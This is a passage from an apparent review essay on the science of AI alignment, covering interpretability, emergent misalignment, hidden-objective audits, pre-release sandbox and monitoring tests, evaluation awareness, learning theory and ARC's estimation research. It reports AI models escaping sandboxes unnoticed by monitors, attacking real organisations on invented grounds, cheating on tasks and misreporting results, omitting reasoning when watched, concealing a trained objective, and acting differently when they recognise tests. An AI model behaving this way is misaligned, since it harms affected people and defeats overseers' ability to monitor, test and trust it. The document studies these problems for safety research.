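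Another experiment surprised Lindsey and colleagues. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Because language models produce one word at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features there and activating one for "green" changed the final word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

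Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the substitute model may have had no feature for the planned word. The method also takes the attention patterns, which govern how the model moves information between positions, from the original model without explaining them. Because the researchers chose which prompts to try, the one-quarter figure is not an estimate of how much of the model's ordinary work anyone understands.

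"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its cases as existence proofs and does not guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. Even so, one model that plans a rhyme is enough to refute the claim that no language model plans ahead, and that refutation will still hold as new models appear.

The two-step reasoning has so far carried over to another company's model more clearly than the planning has. Researchers released an open version of the tool in 2025 and found the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma 2, a much smaller model from Google. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen then looked for planning in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and found that it increased with size on simple tasks. In models that planned, for example, a feature for "accountant" led the model to write "an" instead of "a" before the word. On rhyming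 couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

### Full understanding or useful tools?

Explaining a quarter of the prompts could be a good start or a sign that full explanation is out of reach. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to the more pessimistic view. In March 2025 the team reported using sparse autoencoders, a related tool for breaking a network's activity into features, to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity fitted to detect one thing, did better, particularly on requests unlike those in its training data. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

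That December, Nanda and colleagues set out what they called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. They argued that researchers should start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and use the simplest method that works, rather than aim to reverse engineer networks completely. In their view, if reading the model's written reasoning or asking it a question works as well as studying its features, researchers should use the simpler method.

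Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand networks fully, was doing better than this suggested. Gao had recently helped train small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. This forced each computation into few connections, so the team could work out in detail how the models did simple tasks, such as ending quoted text in a computer program with the matching quotation mark. Such models cost far more to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody would use them as products. They show that researchers can completely explain a small piece of behaviour, at least in a network designed for that purpose.

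The disagreement matters here because the two kinds of work probably have different lifespans. A probe for harmful requests is useful immediately, but it fits one set of weights, and someone has to refit and recheck it for the next model. A full explanation of how networks do something might apply to many models, if they tend to do it in the same way. Ngo's complaint that the field has given up deep science applies directly to the pragmatic programme. But nobody yet has a full explanation of any model in common use, so for now a working probe is the better option.

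The pragmatic approach had become part of routine testing by late 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes its use in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly an internal state influenced what the model did. A score of 6 or more means the tools connected the state to a concrete choice. The method explains much less than the model's full computation, but it assesses an influence that developers need to check for in every new model.

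### Training a model to have a flaw

Researchers can't easily tell whether an investigation of an ordinary model has missed something, because nobody knows in advance what flaws the model has. They therefore train *model organisms*, models with a deliberate flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease.

The best-known flaw of this kind was partly an accident. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and trained it on 6,000 examples of coding help that included a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some argued that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

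Two of their comparisons help explain it. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, training on the same code had almost no wider effect. So the insecure code was not enough by itself, and the answers apparently also had to deceive someone. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when they contained the phrase. Anyone who tested this model without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

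The original method, training on insecure code, had much less effect on other models. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini almost never did. But Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon got much stronger effects by replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including a model with only half a billion weights. Someone who had tried only insecure code on small open models would reasonably have concluded that the effect was specific to GPT-4o. The general pattern, that training on narrow harmful behaviour can have broad effects, became one of the best-replicated results in the field.

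Emergent misalignment is also easier to reverse than it first appeared. A team at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after the training that causes it, and that normally responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misaligned. The team also found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored a misaligned model. Accidental emergent misalignment is therefore less frightening if the developer notices it.

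Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors would notice a flaw that a model had learned to conceal. They invented 52 supposed biases of the reward models used in RLHF, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong. They trained a Claude model on documents describing these biases and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited the biases they had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it not to admit this aim.

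Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Anthropic later built AI agents to do the same kind of audit. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded in 42%.

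The exercise was a rare direct test of auditing, since the organisers knew the answer. But it was easier than a real audit in some ways, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents that described the biases outright. An objective that arose by itself during training would leave no such documents. The result still shows how much access matters, and outside auditors often have no more access than the fourth team had.

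### Tests before release

Developers now study every major model before release and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's models come in pairs, with Mythos and Fable sharing the same weights. Fable is the public version, with stricter safeguards. The card for Mythos 5.1 covers whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, whether it could speed up AI research, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, how it responds to harmful requests, and the risk of misalignment.

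The misalignment tests have become quite varied. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through sections of the Mythos 5.2 card on reward hacking during training, the model's response to impossible tasks, and its honesty. Other sections cover tests for bias in the model's own favour, attempts to protect its goals from retraining, and the ability to control what its written reasoning reveals.

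Many of the results are rates. One comes from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Claude model, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

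The result depends a great deal on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in insecure sandboxes and leaves something outside that would help. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. The rate of reaching outside also fell by up to 96% when developers took simple precautions, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report a weakness. The rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, and may be very different for a user who sets up the sandbox differently.

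These tests measure what a model tends to do, while others measure what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, told models to try to break out of simulated sandboxes while an automated monitor watched their actions. According to a summary of the results by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with below 15% for models AISI had tested earlier. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so if refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. A developer needs to know both what a model tends to do and what it can do, because Mythos 5.2 can be less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox and still be better at it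 than earlier models.

Developers then have to turn dozens of measurements into one judgement. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is "low", but describes the company's final ratings as "a function of vibes". Developers have no agreed formula for combining the measurements, and it is hard to see how they could have one while nobody knows how test results relate to behaviour in high-stakes situations.

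Anthropic rated this risk "very low" until the summer of 2026, when it raised the rating to "low" after several Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for further cases. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic had not known about these incidents, the oldest of which dated from January, so the earlier rating had been based on incomplete evidence rather than going out of date.

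### When the next model behaves differently

The drop from 39% to 3.3% is a factor of about 12. Taken at face value, it means that a study of Mythos 5 would have been a very poor guide to how Opus 5.5 would behave in the same test. This change was an improvement, but nothing about the method guarantees that the next change will be.

Anthropic nonetheless has to rely partly on such forecasts. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. One of the four claims supporting this argument is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely. That experience is reasonable evidence as long as the company trains successive models in similar ways. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale, which is when experience with earlier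 models would be least useful.

Findings about one company's models are even weaker evidence about another company's. A researcher who tested only Qwen 3 for reward hacking would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenAI's open models, and one who tested only GPT-5 for shutdown resistance would have been wrong about Grok 4.

Some findings do hold across companies. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access on, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid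 justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Both problems were especially marked in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results.

Emergent misalignment fits the same description. Its rate varied enormously between models, and the original training data often failed to produce it, but the qualitative effect appeared in one model family after another. Researchers who want their findings about models to last may have to give up precision, as Levins did. The finding that models sometimes invent reasons to think a target isn't real will probably be useful for longer than any figure for how often Mythos 5 did so. But a company deciding whether to release a particular model next week needs the figure.

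### When the method stops working

Tools that worked on one model can also fail on the next. The clearest example is monitoring, in which one AI reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes while it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

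One such property is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. When AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests solved would take the same student about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check reasoning that the model does not write.

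Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often they do this without an instruction. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nevertheless treats monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it does harm. Monitors still caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that required the most complicated actions, which supports this approach.

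This kind of decay is more dangerous than a change in behaviour because it can look like an improvement. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of one model's runs and 1% of its successor's. The successor may be better behaved, or it may still misbehave in 5% of runs but show it less, so that the monitor catches only a fifth of the cases.

Researchers can use model organisms to tell these apart. They can plant a known flaw in the new model and see whether the monitor still finds it, as Marks and colleagues did to test human auditors. They have to repeat this for each new model, since a monitor's success with one generation is weak evidence that it will work on the next. The substitute network used in circuit tracing has the same limitation, because it imitates one set of weights. The success rate of about a quarter applies only to that substitute, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues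 tried.

### When the model recognises the test

Even a method that works perfectly can give a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily conclude that it is in one, or change what it does. Anthropic's internal measure is more relevant because it counts the transcripts in which the model treats the situation as a test and this shapes a substantive choice. cheema reports a share of 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. We can't compare the 43% directly with AISI's 96% because the two figures come from different tests. cheema's main objection is that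 Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers of the system card therefore can't correct for it.

The possible error is large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs and recognises 96% of the runs as tests. If it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, it must misbehave in 75% of the remaining runs. This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is anything like it. But a low overall rate can't rule it out, even if measured exactly, and measuring rare failures takes a very large number of samples.

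In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested, and the results for Fable 5.2 already made that post out of date.

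This experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but two further observations support its result. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark made up of such temptations, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. It still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. It also misreported the numbers its solutions used, so peralice at first thought the automated graders had wrongly accused it. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of Fable 5.2's improvement on the benchmark comes from recognising a trap.

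In the AISI incident, awareness of testing seems to have had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 attacked people partly on the grounds that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, rather than dismissing it on the assumption that the model would act differently if it knew the people were real. Their reasons are that the model's justifications were often invalid and that the people in the original incident really existed.

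So recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it is, and a correction that suits Fable 5.2 would be wrong for Mythos 5. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative in both cases, but good behaviour is informative only to the extent that the model didn't recognise the test or would have behaved the same way anyway.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test therefore has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to stay within the limits of a sandbox, or they may be better at noticing that someone has left a sandbox open on purpose. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports the same disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about why newer models behaved better when researchers repeated the July exercise.

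Researchers can try to separate the explanations by changing what the model believes. peralice did this with one line of text, and Højmark and colleagues did it more thoroughly by training models on invented documents. Researchers can also use interpretability to suppress the internal activity associated with being in a test. Anthropic did this when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour rose in some cases. Doing the same to Mythos 5.2, in the same weakened sandbox, would show how much of the 3.1% depends on the model recognising the test, provided researchers could still find the right activity to suppress.

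## Can there be a theory of neural networks as a class?

Researchers in the science of deep learning look for laws that hold for neural networks in general, because a finding about one model may not hold for the next release, and a theorem about ideal agents may never apply to a real model. They assume that future AI will be built from neural networks, and little else about it.

### The case for assuming a neural network

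The assumption that AI will be a neural network looks safe for the near future. Christiano correctly forecast in 2016 that powerful AI could come from known methods. He wrote in 2026 that the changes still to come before AI is broadly superhuman may be smaller than those of the past ten years.

It also fits the alignment problem better than an assumption about agents does. Training covers a limited set of examples, and infinitely many functions agree on those examples but differ elsewhere. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the preference for some functions over others that comes from its design and training method. A network can therefore do well in training for reasons that lead it to misbehave later, even if its designers chose the training goal perfectly. This problem comes from how people make the system, so a general theory of agents explains little about it.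 AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, argues that a model's behavior in new situations depends more on these biases than on its training score.

Neural networks have regularities that hold over a wide range of sizes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the number of weights. The exponent was about 0.076, so ten times as many weights cut the loss by about 16%, provided there was enough data. Kaplan's team concluded that a developer with ten times the computing budget should train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for the same increase in budget, model size and the amount of text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The law kept its general form, but the advice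 that depended on its exact numbers had to change.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that these laws arise because a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most useful, and the usefulness of the skills follows a power law. If so, a network is unlikely to suddenly acquire a simple core of general intelligence late in training, because it would have learned anything so small and useful early on. This would matter for safety because some researchers expect alignment methods to fail at such a jump.

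The explanation is still a hypothesis, though. AISI lists the cause of scaling laws among its research problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of language model theory, calls theoretical understanding of these models "disproportionately nascent". It also points out that some behaviour appears only in large models, so a law found in small ones may miss it.

Christiano accepts the objection that AI systems may later design successors that are not neural networks. He thinks alignment research can show people how to align systems of the current kind, but can't guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the AIs it builds. It seems reasonable to limit the research in this way, since an aligned and very capable AI would at least be working on how to align its successors.

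The class of neural networks is also too broad in one respect. A large enough network can imitate any logic circuit, so someone who sets the weights by hand can hide almost anything in it. For example, a network could behave well on every input except one 256-bit password, and no realistic number of tests would find the exception. A useful theory therefore has to either describe the networks that training tends to produce or provide a general method for analysing one network at a time.

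### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing singular learning theory in the late 1990s. It implies that learning favours solutions for which many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its loss is either *w*² or *w*⁴, both of which are zero at *w* = 0. The loss *w*² is below *e* when *w* lies between −*e*^(1/2) and *e*^(1/2), a range of width 2*e*^(1/2). For *w*⁴ the range has width 2*e*^(1/4). At *e* = 0.0001 the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so a random weight between −1 and 1 is ten times as likely to fall in the range for *w*⁴. At *e* = 0.00000001 it is a hundred times as likely.

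More generally, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within *e* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *e*^λ as *e* approaches zero, sometimes with an extra factor that depends on log(1/*e*). The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. It is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴, and a lower coefficient means more nearby settings are almost as good as the best one. If a model has *d* weights and each adds its own *w*² term to the loss, λ is *d*/2.

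Neural networks usually have a lower coefficient than *d*/2, because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is proportional to (*ab*)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region where (*ab*)² is below 0.0001 has an area of about 0.22. For *a*² + *b*², which is zero only when both weights are zero, the region has an area of about 0.0003. The second loss has a coefficient of 1, which is *d*/2 for two weights, while the first has a coefficient of 1/2, which is *d*/2 for one weight.

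Watanabe proved what this implies for a Bayesian learner, which begins with some belief about every possible setting of the weights and updates it on *n* examples. Roughly, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

*n*L + λ log *n*,

where L is the average loss of the best solution there. Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.001 lower than solution B, but its learning coefficient is higher by 5. The learner prefers B until 0.001*n* exceeds 5 log *n*, which happens at about 55,000 examples, and then switches to A. The theory therefore predicts that a learner can change abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate and complicated one as it sees more data.

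Real training is not Bayesian, because gradient descent follows a single path from a single starting point. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that small networks trained by gradient descent reached each function roughly as often as a Bayesian learner would predict. That is encouraging, but nobody has proved anything similar for large language models.

Researchers can still measure the coefficient in trained networks. Edmund Lau and colleagues move a network's weights at random near the solution, while pulling them back towards low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. A lower coefficient gives a smaller rise. They tested the method on linear networks, where theory gives the exact answer, and it was accurate for up to 100 million weights.

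Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training a language model with about three million weights. They divided training into stages according to how the coefficient was changing, and these stages matched changes in what the model could do. It first learned which words tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later developed a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the same text. The researchers could therefore detect changes inside the model without having to specify what to look for. In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues found that, in the Pythia family of open language models, the coefficient closely tracked how far they could compress a model before its performance suffered.

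The coefficient therefore seems to measure a real kind of complexity, but its use for alignment is still speculative. AISI asks whether it can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. It also asks whether *susceptibilities*, a related measure of how a model responds to small changes in its training data, could show what data would produce a desired change in behaviour. The coefficient alone can't distinguish an honest network from an equally complex dishonest one. Simplicity isn't reassuring in itself either, because a harmful goal can be simple.

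### How much testing can rule out

Any theory that aims to predict a network's failures has to compete with running the network many times and counting the failures. Suppose the network fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small and drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials.

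A model that fails on only one in a million requests would still fail about 1,000 times a day if it answered a billion requests a day. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, developers would need about three billion trials with no failures. The trials must also resemble real use, so the result means little if the model can detect tests or if people start to use it differently.

### The matching sampling principle

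The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded and returned to lead in 2026, wants to estimate failure rates without waiting for failures to occur. It is developing mechanistic estimators, algorithms that predict a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of measuring it on sample inputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help us estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds in one case in a million. If we can establish from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about a million samples each.

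Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand. ARC's explanations would be in a formal language and might be as large as the network itself, so only an algorithm could use them. This removes one obstacle to a complete explanation, but people would have to trust the algorithm.

ARC's main conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that good enough explanations always exist. For every network design, there should be an estimator that takes the network's weights, an explanation of at most roughly the same size, and a precision ε. It must satisfy three conditions:

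1. It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its average squared error is no greater than that of 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy an early version of this requirement by stating the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. For a chess-playing network, the context might be a position, and the estimator would have to predict the network's chance of winning from that position. There are too many positions for a short explanation to list the answer for each one.

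The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some facts have no explanation shorter than a list of cases. Suppose a program reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and the outputs for the 1,024 settings of those ten bits follow no pattern. Even knowing that only ten bits matter, the estimator still has to check the cases. If it has time for only 512 of them, it does only slightly better than 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

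An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. This algorithm may take at most about as long as training. If it took exactly as long, building the explanation would double the total compute.

Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation, a view many mathematicians and physicists hold in some form. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the network was. He gives the second bet less than an even chance, and ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

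### An estimator for wide random networks

ARC's best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function, such as the ReLU described earlier, to every result. The length of the list is the network's width. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers networks whose weights are random, as they are before training, and whose inputs follow a bell curve.

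If the input *z* to a single ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. We can calculate this without running the ReLU on any inputs, while an average over 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. The next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights. Sums of many nearly independent numbers also roughly follow a bell curve, so we can continue the calculation layer by layer.

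The approximation isn't perfect, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants. The first two orders are the averages and the covariances, which measure how pairs of numbers vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its average squared error shrinks as 1/*n*^K, where *n* is the width.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of any fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the algorithm is *n* times faster, apart from constant factors. The theorem requires ε² to be at most about 1/*n*² and covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, though the algorithm also worked in experiments with ReLU.

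At width 256, the faster versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

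The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a test for whether a number exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. Their algorithm used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. If none of those samples exceeded 3, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the probability was below about one in 1,900. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%.

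The work of Wu and colleagues is a good example of general theory leading to a practical method. When they removed two refinements derived from their error analysis, the algorithm's error no longer fell as the networks got wider. The theorem is about a class of networks, but the algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to make a prediction about it. Much of the earlier theory of wide networks describes how networks behave on a fixed input, averaged over all possible weights, so it is much less informative about any particular network.

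Depth is a serious problem, however. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/*n*)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and *n* is the width. At width 256 and K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the error by 512. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that existing methods break down as depth grows. In a blog post about the contest, jamesrahenry reports that running the network on random inputs was still the best approach in Phase 1, where the networks had 32 layers.

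### From random weights to trained ones

Knowing how often an untrained network fails isn't useful in itself, but ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

That step is difficult because training can make higher-order departures from a bell curve important, and the current algorithm leaves them out. An explanation would have to identify which ones to track. One idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which the explanation would describe.

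ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, suggests how far such a theory is from complete. Some of the networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten weights and reads two numbers. ARC calculated from the weights that this network should make an error about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC also more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights.

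ARC does not yet fully understand a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one keeps a running record of the largest number before the latest one. But most of the other neurons have denser connections, and small errors in the analysis build up. ARC has not turned this partial understanding into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

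Researchers have had some success estimating the probability of rare events in trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from 2025, describes methods that use a network's internals and beat plain sampling on transformers with up to four layers. Importance sampling, which favors inputs that are more likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for that bias, did better still. So theorists have to compete with improved testing methods as well as plain sampling.

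*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to use its estimators on powerful models. Developers would detect structure as training adds it, turn it into advice for an estimator, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to reduce this estimate. A model could learn to avoid a disaster that never appeared in any sample, which is difficult with ordinary training.

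In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used an estimator in this way to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimator is reliable only for random weights. The full plan also needs a precise definition of catastrophe. ARC suggests using other AI systems to detect catastrophes, but acknowledges that a model cleverer than its detector could fool it.

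### Real inputs and the meaning of "mechanistic"

Even a perfect estimator for trained weights would need a description of the inputs. No formula describes the requests people send to a chatbot the way one describes a bell curve. Developers have only a large collection of examples, and some facts about those examples can't be deduced from anything else. For instance, the word "Obama" often follows "Barack", and anyone explaining a language model has to take this as given.

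David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans, asked where ARC should stop accepting such facts without explanation. If "Obama follows Barack" needs no explanation, perhaps "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to" needs none either. The method would then miss a deceptive model. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything about the computation itself and to accept only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few weights to represent, while the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real language model, and ARC has set the problem aside until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

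ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network returned 1 on each of 100 inputs, and the only available argument gave reason to expect an average output of 0. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 but keep its estimate of 0 for the rest. ARC believes that if the network does always return 1, there is a short explanation for this, which the estimator could use.

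Nobody can prove or refute the matching sampling principle until someone defines "mechanistic". Ordinary sampling already meets the principle's requirements on time and accuracy, so the principle is trivial unless the definition excludes sampling. Individual estimators can be tested without the definition, because anyone can check whether one is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

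### Compact proofs

An estimator can be right on average but badly wrong about a particular network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on the accuracy of particular trained transformers. In the main experiment, the transformers had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

The simplest proof is to run the transformer on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the transformer works. But each additional number in the list makes the proof at least 64 times as long, so this method is infeasible for a language model.

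Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by using what they knew about the mechanism. The transformers paid more attention to larger numbers and then copied the number that received the most attention. A proof can therefore check how much extra attention the largest number gets and consider only the worst combination of the others, instead of running every combination. The computation then grew with the third power of the range of numbers or less, instead of the fourth.

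"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 ways of proving lower bounds on accuracy across 151 trained transformers. Shorter proofs usually gave weaker bounds and required more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. Proof length and tightness can therefore be used to test whether researchers have understood a network, and circuit tracing and similar methods lack such a test.

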